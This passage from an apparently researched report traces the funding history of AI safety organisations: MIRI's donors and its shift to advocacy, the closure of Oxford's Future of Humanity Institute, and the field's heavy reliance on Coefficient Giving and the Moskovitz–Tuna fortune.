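| 2018 | 5.71 | 5.52 | 3.66 | 8.91 |
| 2019 | 4.76 | 4.55 | 6.05 | 8.62 |
| 2020 | 7.84 | 7.63 | 7.72 | 9.56 |
| 2021 | 25.56 | 25.77 | 6.81 | 29.61 |
| 2022 | 1.91 | 1.60 | 5.33 | 23.76 |
| 2023 | 1.86 | 1.20 | 6.88 | 19.66 |
| 2024 | 1.53 | 0.60 | 6.51 | 15.24 |

Contributions exceed revenue in 2014 and 2021 because MIRI lost money on assets it sold.

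Until 2016 the institute depended on individual supporters and a few patrons. The Thiel Foundation has given a total of $1.63 million. Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype who now gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has given about the same amount directly. The summer fundraiser of 2015 raised $631,957 from 263 donors (Soares, 2015), about 40% of that year's contributions. *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* records $589,248 from 251 donors in 2016, against a goal of $750,000. The average gift in both drives was over $2,300, far more than a typical small donor gives. Many of these readers probably worked in software, where salaries were high.

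### Open Philanthropy pays, with reservations

By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, and he helped decide on its first grant to MIRI. The staff found MIRI's research so hard to judge that they organised an unusually thorough review. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and had its own technical advisers and eight outside academics examine them. One of the staff, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

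The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though one paper was a clear exception. Together, the results were comparable to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's systems. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work. That may have been true, but it meant that a poor review could not, in practice, count as evidence against the research.

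Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year, which would have met most of its needs, but gave $500,000 for one year. It valued MIRI's early writing on how to give AI the right goals, and the researchers MIRI had drawn into the field. It also thought its own assessment might be wrong. Among its reservations was MIRI's undiplomatic style, which it believed had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the whole problem.

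Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI then grew sharply, although its doubts remained. In 2017 a leading machine-learning researcher praised MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)* (2017) gave this review as a main reason for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years, but said that the advisers' views on balance still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, and it added $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020. A committee set the size of the 2020 grant, and Open Philanthropy said it saw the pros and cons much as before. MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy's money to cover roughly 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021.

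Part of the 2020 grant was to come from Ben Delo, a founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. After prosecutors charged Delo, Open Philanthropy ended its partnership with him, and Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna paid the full amount. Relying on one large funder protected MIRI in this case, because a project that had dealt with Delo directly could have lost $1.46 million.

### The turn to advocacy

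Cryptocurrency investors soon made MIRI much less dependent on Open Philanthropy. MIRI received $25.8 million in contributions in 2021, over 40% of its total for 2010 to 2024. An anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave in 2018 and 2021, is first on MIRI's list of its largest donors. The list appears to be ordered by amount, which would mean this person gave more than Open Philanthropy's total of $15.9 million. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's inventor, has given MIRI $5.4 million, far less than he gave the Future of Life Institute.

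Over the next three years, MIRI ran no fundraiser, spent $18.7 million and took in only $5.3 million. It also gave up on its main strategy. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI said it had become increasingly pessimistic about solving alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, in time. It had become somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to stop AI development. Public communication and policy were now its top priority, and Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, became chief executive. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024), the communications manager, Gretta Duleba, said the aim was to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

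One reader of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) asked whether staff recruited for technical skill and optimism about alignment could do this very different job. MIRI largely hired other people to do it. By late 2025 it had about seven full-time communications staff, including Soares and Yudkowsky, and a technical governance team that drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Only a little alignment research remained. A member of the communications team, replying to Roko (2024), noted that MIRI's 501(c)(3) status limited what it could do in Washington.

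The largest project was a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. It argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". It reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, according to MIRI (2025), and won praise from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke, a retired three-star general, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. Karnofsky's 2012 complaint that the institute could not get impressive endorsements no longer applied, although some journalists dismissed the book.

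The effect on policy is much less certain. Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, but politicians often say such things to authors. MIRI thought it too early to judge, and still hoped to hire someone to measure which arguments worked. The campaign cost far more than the book earned.

MIRI expected to spend $7.1 million in 2025 and end the year with $10 million. It wanted enough for two years at a projected $8 million a year, so it held its first fundraiser since 2019, with a target of $6 million. About 350 people gave $1.8 million, which secured another $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, bringing the total to 57% of the target. MIRI had not known how many past donors would fund its new advocacy work. Its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports 155 returning donors, who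 gave 62% of the $1.8 million, and 195 new ones.

An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave $10 million, which ended the shortage. Together with the fundraiser's proceeds, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. The 350 donors supplied only about 11% of the $16.3 million MIRI raised in those months. MIRI could now hire with more confidence, and in 2026 it started a news channel called AI StopWatch and published policy memos.

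### What the readers made possible, and who checked the work

MIRI has said unwelcome things throughout its history, and became blunter after a major funder objected to its style. Its readers helped make this possible. They funded the institute, along with Thiel and a few other patrons, until Open Philanthropy's grants began. A shared interest in its ideas probably also attracted some of the donors who later became rich from cryptocurrency. Readers gave $1.8 million in 2025, enough to cover all of MIRI's spending in 2016 but only a quarter of its spending in 2025. Readers alone could therefore support a small research group, but not the present organisation.

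MIRI's freedom to change course came more directly from the gifts of 2021. With $23.8 million in net assets at the end of 2022, it could abandon the research its funders had paid for without first asking whether they would pay for advocacy. An organisation dependent on annual grants would have had to ask first. The reserves had fallen to little more than a year's spending before Moskovitz, whose fortune had also paid for the Open Philanthropy grants, replenished them.

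The institute's reliance on sympathetic readers also meant that few outsiders judged its work. Karnofsky worried in 2012 that it was too selective about whose feedback it took seriously, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy was still concerned about how little contact the institute had with mainstream academia. LessWrong's readers asked hard questions about theft, management and accounts, but were less able to test the institute's central theory, since many had first learned about AI risk from Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser also suspected that explaining more to supporters might reduce donations, because each statement gave them something else to disagree with.

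The board also has close ties to the institute and its donors. Tax filings list Yudkowsky as chair from 2023. His pay rose from $188,233 in 2022 to $573,477 in 2023 and $599,970 in 2024. The 2024 figure was slightly more than MIRI received in contributions that year. MIRI could afford the salary, and had paid another employee about as much in 2021. But the unpaid directors in 2024 were Evans and Borgeson, both large donors, and Salamon, who had worked with the institute since its early years.

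Critics again questioned MIRI's results in comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) on the Effective Altruism Forum. One pointed out that other organisations had to explain to funders what their money would achieve, and asked why a rational donor should choose MIRI over them. An employee defended the earlier research and the book, speaking personally rather than for MIRI.

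## The Future of Humanity Institute: outside donors inside a university

MIRI's readers paid for research that most academics ignored. Nick Bostrom, who often corresponded with Yudkowsky, brought many of the same ideas to the University of Oxford. The Future of Humanity Institute studied them there from 2005 until the university closed it in April 2024. The institute did not close for lack of money; according to the institute, the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, had stopped it from hiring and fundraising more than three years earlier.

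### From James Martin to Open Philanthropy

Bostrom came to Oxford in 2003 as a postdoctoral fellow. He heard from another young philosopher, Julian Savulescu, that the computing entrepreneur James Martin planned to fund research there on the future, and he made his case to the university's fundraising office. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of this paid for the institute, initially for three years, according to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough 2025), a book chapter based on interviews with Bostrom and former staff.

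The fullest record of its finances comes from Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's final report. Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist and one of Bostrom's first recruits, warns that the report is his own perspective and neither unbiased nor complete. It lists these main sources of money:

| Period | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---:|
| 2006–2012 | James Martin's gift, through what became the Oxford Martin School | £1.3 million |
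| 2012–2014 | Oxford Martin School, for research on future technology | £1.2 million |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million |
| Before 2016 | A few private donors | £0.76 million |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million |
| Mid-2010s | European Research Council | €2 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |

At first the institute employed only three researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes worked on less relevant subjects to bring in money. A European Union project on human enhancement took up much of their time from 2006 to 2008. Amlin later paid for research into whether insurers were creating a shared risk by relying on the same few catastrophe models. Sandberg thought this useful but "not a natural fit". The need for academic money also affected hiring, because faculty from outside the institute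 sat on the appointment panels and had to understand a candidate's work.

Larger donations came after the success of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 bestseller on the dangers of machines much smarter than people. Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant was about three times what the Martin School, Amlin and the private donors had together given by 2016, and was then the largest donation in the faculty's history. The EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* lists over $20 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, and nearly $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy's money came with few conditions, so the researchers could choose subjects for their importance rather than their appeal to academic funders.

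### Recruiting the field

The institute used the new money to train people as well as employ them. It had found that applicants for its ordinary posts were often too focused on narrow topics and not interested enough in connecting them. The Research Scholars Programme, which it started in 2018 under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, gave promising young researchers two years to learn and contribute. The institute also paid for doctoral students across the university, in subjects from law to zoology, and ran a summer programme for undergraduates. Just before the pandemic it had around 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors.

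Some people accepted much worse terms than they could have got elsewhere. Bostrom told Ough about a Yale Law School graduate who started as an unpaid intern, doing office chores such as refilling the coffee machine, and became a junior administrator on a salary that university rules kept very low. A committed movement could supply such people, but relying on them made the institute's administration fragile. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations posts, sometimes worked 22 hours a day.

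The institute had close ties with effective altruism and the rationalist community from early on. Toby Ord, one of its senior researchers, co-founded Giving What We Can. The institute also helped start the blog Overcoming Bias, from which LessWrong grew, and the volunteer-compiled Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* lists it as LessWrong's sponsor in 2009. It ran a joint policy project with the Centre for Effective Altruism, which organises much of the movement. In 2021 the institute moved into Trajan House, an Oxford office building, alongside that centre and similar nonprofits. The occupants shared a lunch room so that people from different organisations would meet, but university rules barred the institute's staff from using the nap room.

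### How the institute shrank

A donor to a university institute gives money to the university, which also employs the researchers. The institute's director can find a donor and choose a candidate, but the university must approve the gift and the appointment. For one small grant, an administrator counted 308 emails between the university's approval and the money becoming available in the institute's faculty account. Sandberg also says that the institute could hardly ever appoint a senior researcher whose subject belonged to another faculty.

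These rules could stop a project even when someone had offered to pay for it. During the first wave of Covid-19, Jan Kulveit, a researcher at the institute, led a forecasting project that served several governments. He wanted to extend it to the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the expansion never happened. The university found the money too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would have spent it on outside software engineers.

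In 2020, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring. The freeze was especially damaging because the institute relied on short contracts. Oxford makes it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so Bostrom hired people for two or three years at a time, and Sandberg estimates that only about 30% received an extension. This let the institute take chances on unusual candidates, but it also meant the institute had to keep hiring. Without new hires, staff numbers were bound to fall as contracts ended and people found other jobs.

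The faculty occasionally relaxed the freeze after negotiation, but staff kept leaving. The institute's largest team, which studied how governments and companies should manage AI, left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Cotton-Barratt resigned that August. By the time Singh left in June 2022, the staff had shrunk to its 2017 size. The faculty replaced her with an administrator who worked a fraction of her hours. Much of Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million remained unspent.

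In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who had come about his computer. The institute formally closed on 16 April.

### What the institute and the university say

Sandberg calls the final years a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". In an earlier article, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough reports that every former staff member who discussed the freezes with him believed they were meant to throttle the institute. Several said relations had worsened after Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty in 2018. Timpson declined to comment.

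The university has said much less. It told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. In another statement, quoted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, it called the decision difficult and thanked the research team. Neither statement mentions the freeze. Bostrom says the university told him it was closing the institute because it did not have the operational bandwidth to manage it.

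The university confirms that it chose to close the institute, and nobody disputes the date. Evidence for the freeze and the decision on contracts comes from the institute's published statement and from former staff, whose accounts agree with each other and with the fall in numbers. The motive is much harder to establish because, as *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* points out, the faculty's reasons for the freeze have not become public.

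The official reason is plausible, since the institute had grown larger than the faculty responsible for it, and Sandberg himself blames the unspent grant partly on the faculty's limited capacity to process appointments. But a shortage of administrators does not obviously explain a ban on raising money, some of which might have paid for more administrators. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, promising big-picture thinking about AI. The lab may need far less administration, but the announcement suggests that the faculty did not object to the subject.

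The institute also made itself hard to manage. Staff annoyed the university by using Gmail instead of its email system and by travelling without risk assessments. They once forgot to cancel a visitor's SIM card and left the faculty to pay for it. These offences were trivial, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an administrator in the institute's earlier years, later wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Sandberg admits that the institute put too little effort into university politics, misjudged how other departments would read its messages, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew.

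Two attempts to improve matters backfired. The institute asked Open Philanthropy to urge the university's vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this went down badly. Then Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter somehow reached the faculty. In it he praised Bostrom as a thinker but described him as a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Bostrom thought the letter was well-meaning but set back the institute's dealings with the administration by about a year.

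In a 2019 exercise on what might destroy the institute, many staff suggested some kind of trouble with the administration, including a hiring freeze. Staff later considered hiring a chief executive to manage the institute under Bostrom's intellectual direction, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty, or leaving the university. They were reluctant to give up the connection with Oxford. Bostrom has since said he wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

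### The 1996 email

In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for an email he had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. He had learned that a critic was likely to make the email public. In it he had claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur. The university suspended him during an investigation. In August a representative told him that the university did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he returned to work.

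The evidence for Timelines Wiki's claim that the controversy led to the closure is weak. The freeze had begun more than two years earlier, and most of the damage was already done. Bostrom says he asked the university whether the email had affected its decision and the university told him it had not. Oxford has not contradicted this. The controversy could still have made the institute harder to save. During his suspension Bostrom could not contact colleagues or work for the institute, and staff say the university refused to discuss the institute's future without him. The decision on contracts came only months after his return.

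### Where the staff went

Jan Leike and Paul Christiano spent time at the institute before helping to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Leike later led alignment research at OpenAI and then joined Anthropic. Katja Grace and others at the institute began the project that became AI Impacts, which gathers experts' views on what to expect from AI. According to Ough, dozens of others from the institute work at leading AI companies, in think tanks or in government.

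Some of the institute's staff moved into grantmaking. Daniel Dewey, whom the institute hired in 2012 to work on AI safety, was at Open Philanthropy by 2016, when he worked on its review of MIRI. Open Philanthropy made its first large grant to the institute in 2017. The people judging the field's organisations had often worked in them, though this does not show that the grant was a favour.

Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that a good part of the institute's research was poor and might even have harmed efforts to understand global risk, because researchers treated AI, disease and climate change as separate dangers instead of asking what in society produces them all. The institute's staff usually replied that such broad causes matter, but that a small group is unlikely to change them quickly. Many of its former staff now hold influential posts, so any faults in its approach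 probably spread with them.

### Cambridge and the Global Priorities Institute

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge was the institute's closest counterpart. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype developer who also gave to MIRI, founded it in 2012. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped set it up while working at the Oxford institute and became its first executive director. Tallinn supplied early money, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation later became a major funder. In 2023 Cambridge brought the centre into a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, alongside other groups that study AI. The centre outlived the Oxford institute.

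The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford seemed to have a safer design. It opened in 2018 to study how to do the most good, with the philosopher Hilary Greaves as founding director. The economist Eva Vivalt succeeded her, taking leave from the University of Toronto, as Vivalt explains in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*. The institute published in established philosophy and economics journals, held 20 academic workshops and sent young economists on to universities such as Stanford and MIT. Open Philanthropy was an important funder here too. After a grant in February 2023, it made two more worth £2.4 million, paid through Oxford and through Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects.

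Ough contrasted the Global Priorities Institute's survival with the closure of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, but it too closed, at the end of July 2025. Its website gives no reason. The university, the funder or the institute's own leaders may have made the decision, so the case cannot show whether Oxford turned against this kind of work. It does show that conventional academic success was not enough to keep an institute open.

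### What Oxford gave, and what it could refuse

Being part of Oxford got the institute a hearing that MIRI had struggled to get. At least eight of its staff presented their work to the British parliament, and Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee. A chapter that Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote together on the ethics of AI brought Yudkowsky's ideas to academics who would probably have ignored them on LessWrong. The university also gained from the association. REF's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, a case study for the national assessment of university research, presents the institute's work as research with wider benefits.

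Being at Oxford also brought the researchers into contact with colleagues who did not share their assumptions, though the two groups judged work differently. Niel Bowerman, the institute's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". When the institute depended on academic funding, it had to satisfy both standards, and it produced 40 journal papers in roughly its first 20 months. Open Philanthropy's money removed much of that pressure, so the researchers were freer to do the work they thought most important. They also had less reason to produce what the faculty valued, though the faculty still controlled appointments.

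Resource dependence theory helps to explain why such a large donor could do so little. Open Philanthropy could give the institute almost any sum it was able to spend, but not permission to hire at Oxford or the use of the university's name. It also had little influence over the university, which had received more than four times as much from James Martin in one gift. The faculty could prevent the institute from using its money, so it did not need to take the money away.

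GovAI's experience suggests that leaving the university earlier might have worked for the institute. GovAI left Oxford in 2021 and has since become one of the leading organisations in its field. But it had already built its reputation at the university, and it left as governments were becoming much more interested in AI. By 2025 Ord and another former researcher, Fin Moorhouse, had joined William MacAskill at Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford with no formal connection to the university.

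## Coefficient Giving: a field with one dominant donor

MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute both came to rely on Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. It supplies more than half of the money that the main AI safety funders give away, and most of that money comes from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The nuclear field went into crisis when the MacArthur Foundation withdrew a smaller share, less than a third of the field's private funding.

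### From Good Ventures to Coefficient Giving

Moskovitz and Tuna set up Good Ventures in 2011 to give away their Facebook fortune. The foundation soon began working with the charity evaluator GiveWell, in a partnership called GiveWell Labs, to look for causes that had thinner evidence than global health but might have larger benefits. The partnership became Open Philanthropy in 2014 and separated from GiveWell in 2017. Its staff investigated possible grants, and Good Ventures paid for most of the grants made. The couple's fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion given away so far, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

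Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that the case for working on AI ten years ago was "a low probability, but a really big outcome". Berger had joined to research global health and was a bit sceptical of the AI work.

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* says the organisation began as a vehicle for Good Ventures' giving and had launched several multi-donor funds in global health and economic development before the change. The new name suited an organisation that wanted to work with more donors. It still funds much of effective altruism's infrastructure, though Berger says the label "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point" and that many of his staff come from outside the movement.

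### How a grant is found and approved

Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees through its own research. If its grantmakers think a new organisation is needed, they try to help create it. Outsiders can also apply through its calls for proposals. In late 2026 these covered training programmes, events and other field-building, and Coefficient Giving promised decisions within three months. Project Tailwind, launched in September 2026, seeks founders for new AI safety organisations and offers funding of $200,000 to more than $200 million.

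One grantmaker leads the investigation of each proposal. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one other person, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which describes how managers cut steps and shortened investigations in 2026. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, 12 days after the first conversation. The money is for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. In 2016, by contrast, Open Philanthropy sent MIRI's papers to eight outside academics before granting it $500,000.

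Tsimerman's ability needed less checking than MIRI's, although a Fields Medal is weak evidence that someone can run an institute. Quick decisions spare applicants months of uncertainty and let a short-staffed organisation handle more grants, but they give each grantmaker more power over which organisations exist.

### The large grants of 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

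Coefficient Giving cites two reasons for the increase. Many experts now think that AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years. It also expects a wave of new donors, and is making some grants now so that organisations will be large enough to use the new money well, though nobody has promised it yet.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, of $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that uses mathematical theory and experiments to study how to make AI systems safe. Resolution says that $108 million is a base grant, and that the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, though Resolution hopes to attract others once it has results. The base grant includes a small budget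 for grants to other researchers.

Redwood Research develops ways to keep AI systems under control even if they try to evade it. It received $36 million in November 2025, and Coefficient Giving's grantmakers have since recommended more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is getting $68 million over three years, more than twice what Coefficient Giving gave it in the previous four years. The grantmakers had encouraged both organisations to propose something bigger. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, so it will have a much larger payroll to cover when the grant runs out.

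### How concentrated the money is

Manifund's November 2026 survey lists, in millions of dollars, what the main AI safety funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
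| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not listed | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund, formerly the Long-Term Future Fund | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |

Coefficient Giving's share was about 72% in 2025 ($409 million of $566 million) and is projected to be about 54% in 2026 ($1,000 million of $1,852 million). The projected fall depends heavily on funders' plans. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate, and by November the foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it was finalising in June. Without that $250 million, Coefficient Giving's 2026 share would be about 62%. Longview has removed its $200 million target from its website, and Macroscopic's "up to $100m" also covers other causes.

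The table counts some dollars twice. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot, which makes its own grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors for urgent projects, gives partly through Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Even if all of BlueDot's grants came from Coefficient Giving, these overlaps would total about $16 million, less than 1% of the 2026 figure.

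Counting by donor makes more difference. Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and about $5 million of the first Lightcone Commons round. Adding these to Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, and removing the overlaps, gives $1,034 million out of $1,836 million, or about 56%. The true figure could be somewhat lower because Coefficient Giving has other donors, or higher because Moskovitz also gives directly, as he did to MIRI. Jaan Tallinn, probably the field's next best-known individual donor, accounts for about $44 million through the same two schemes, or 2.4%.

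These percentages also depend on how the field is defined. Manifund's $409 million for 2025 includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks generally. Using Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million instead lowers its share that year to 69%. Coefficient Giving has also estimated that philanthropic spending on climate change, at $9–15 billion a year, is about 20 times what philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2024. That implies a total of $450–750 million for AI safety, of which its own $168 million would be at most 37%. It was probably using a broader definition of the field for the total than for its own grants.

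### The next largest grantmakers

Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises rich donors. It designs a plan for each client and recommends grants, and it also runs its own funds. It directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice the 2024 amount. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research. It funds work on AI misuse, on cooperation between advanced AI systems and on whether such systems could have interests that deserve protection. It looks for projects itself and does not answer most proposals.

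The Astralis Foundation funds AI safety and governance work in Europe, and AI safety work and international cooperation in Asia, including China. It raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months. By August 2026, it had mobilised over $60 million more that year.

Each of the three could replace a moderate grant from Coefficient Giving, but none could easily replace a large one. The $160 million for Resolution is more than either Macroscopic or Astralis plans to give in total in 2026. None of the three has an open application for AI safety work, so an organisation that Coefficient Giving turns down may have to wait for one of them to find it.

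### What depending on Good Ventures did

In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several areas related to AI safety, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, rationalist community institutions such as LessWrong, outreach to school pupils, and research on whether AI systems could be conscious. The reasons were mainly non-financial. Moskovitz said that controversial grants took up the couple's attention and hurt their reputation, and that they wanted fewer things to answer for.

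Their advisers did not always agree. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published under the old name, states that staff sometimes find outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chooses not to pursue, such as conservative groups that might do influential work on AI policy. One person who helped distribute the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money in 2024 made a rough guess that groups in the excluded categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money, and had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as others to get a grant. Whatever the exact figures, the excluded groups certainly had fewer places to apply.

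The exclusions had partly ended by 2026. Moskovitz was by then helping to fund Lightcone Commons, which the head of LessWrong runs, and had given $10 million to MIRI. Rationalist organisations had therefore regained access to the same fortune through schemes run by other people. Giving this way may take less of a donor's attention and expose the donor to less criticism over any single grant.

Many of Coefficient Giving's leading grantees limit how much they will take from one source. Policy groups have the strongest reason to, because officials ask who funds them. A right-leaning group in Washington benefits from having recognisably right-leaning funders, and a group in Brussels benefits from having European ones.

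Such a limit creates an implicit match. Suppose an organisation will take no more than half its income from Good Ventures, and Good Ventures is willing to give more. Every extra dollar from someone else then allows the organisation to accept another from Good Ventures. If the limit is a fraction *c* of total income, each new dollar allows it to accept *c*/(1 − *c*) dollars more, which is $1 at 50% and about 67 cents at 40%. Good Ventures would probably have spent that money on another charity, so the new donor should take credit only for the difference in value between the two uses.

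Coefficient Giving used the match to argue for more funders, and it sometimes offers a formal match. It also argued that other donors could correct its blind spots. It admitted that it had been slow to see that progress in AI was making technical safety research more valuable, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had supported some of this research in the meantime. It claimed that it could usually offer outside donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety, meaning the least promising grants that Good Ventures still makes.

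Coefficient Giving wants to advise these donors, so it has an interest in making this claim, and nobody can measure cost-effectiveness in this field very precisely. But it is also admitting that the couple's preferences and their grantees' limits keep money from its best use, since the claim implies that better grants than Good Ventures' weakest ones go unfunded. The estimate also dates from before Coefficient Giving's AI budget nearly tripled, which may have changed its marginal grants.

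### Would two large funders be better than one?

Some advisers to wealthy donors want new money to build a second Coefficient Giving rather than double the size of the first. They compare the field to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. An organisation that Coefficient Giving misjudges may close, because nobody else can become its main funder. One adviser recalls strategy meetings in which staff asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. Anyone who advises donors or runs a fund would benefit from money going elsewhere, but the account is plausible.

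Coefficient Giving only partly resembles a monopsony. A single buyer normally holds prices down, but Coefficient Giving has encouraged grantees to spend more and raise salaries, and Resolution pays well above nonprofit norms. Grantees are at risk because one organisation's judgement affects nearly all of them, as resource dependence theory would predict, and generous grants may increase that risk.

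New funders would bring their own problems. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so a new foundation may hire them from an existing one. The OpenAI Foundation has already hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on disease, and it has also hired the head of AI safety grants at Schmidt Sciences. If new foundations' staff share the views of the old ones, adding funders won't make grant decisions much more varied. Having more independent funders also makes it easier for a harmful project to find money, since only the most optimistic funder has to approve it. This is a serious worry in AI safety, where research can end up helping people build more dangerous systems. Having a few large funders that discuss grants with each other would reduce this risk, but close coordination would also make them less independent.

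Coefficient Giving's own plan to advise other donors also solves only part of the problem. By October 2025 it was advising more than 20 individuals who gave significant amounts to AI safety, and a year later it appointed an executive to expand that service. Having more donors protects grantees if one donor loses interest, but not if they all follow the same mistaken advice. However, it also refers donors to Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which advise independently.

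A fall in the value of AI companies could hurt several funders at once. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn both have much of their wealth tied to AI. Coefficient Giving hopes for new donors, many of whom own shares in AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, therefore argues that independent scrutiny of those companies is coming to depend on their market value. Having more funders would give little protection against a fall in that value unless some of them had made their money in another industry.

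### Research and advocacy

Another complaint is that the field's funders prefer research to advocacy. An advocate who had run a group in Washington counted about three researchers for every advocate working on American AI policy. On the main funders' grantmaking teams, the advocate counted four people with research backgrounds for every advocate. The advocate also found that almost none of these grantmakers had made grants outside effective altruism, and that they seldom used written criteria. Without criteria, grantmakers can unknowingly favour work they understand, and applicants never learn what they would have had to achieve to get funding.

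The grants that Coefficient Giving chose to publicise in 2026 fit this description. Resolution, Redwood, Epoch and Tsimerman's institute account for about $308 million, and all four do research or recruit researchers. But a funder expecting attacks on its political influence has reason to publicise its grants to scientists, so these examples may not represent the whole billion. Coefficient Giving has also hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

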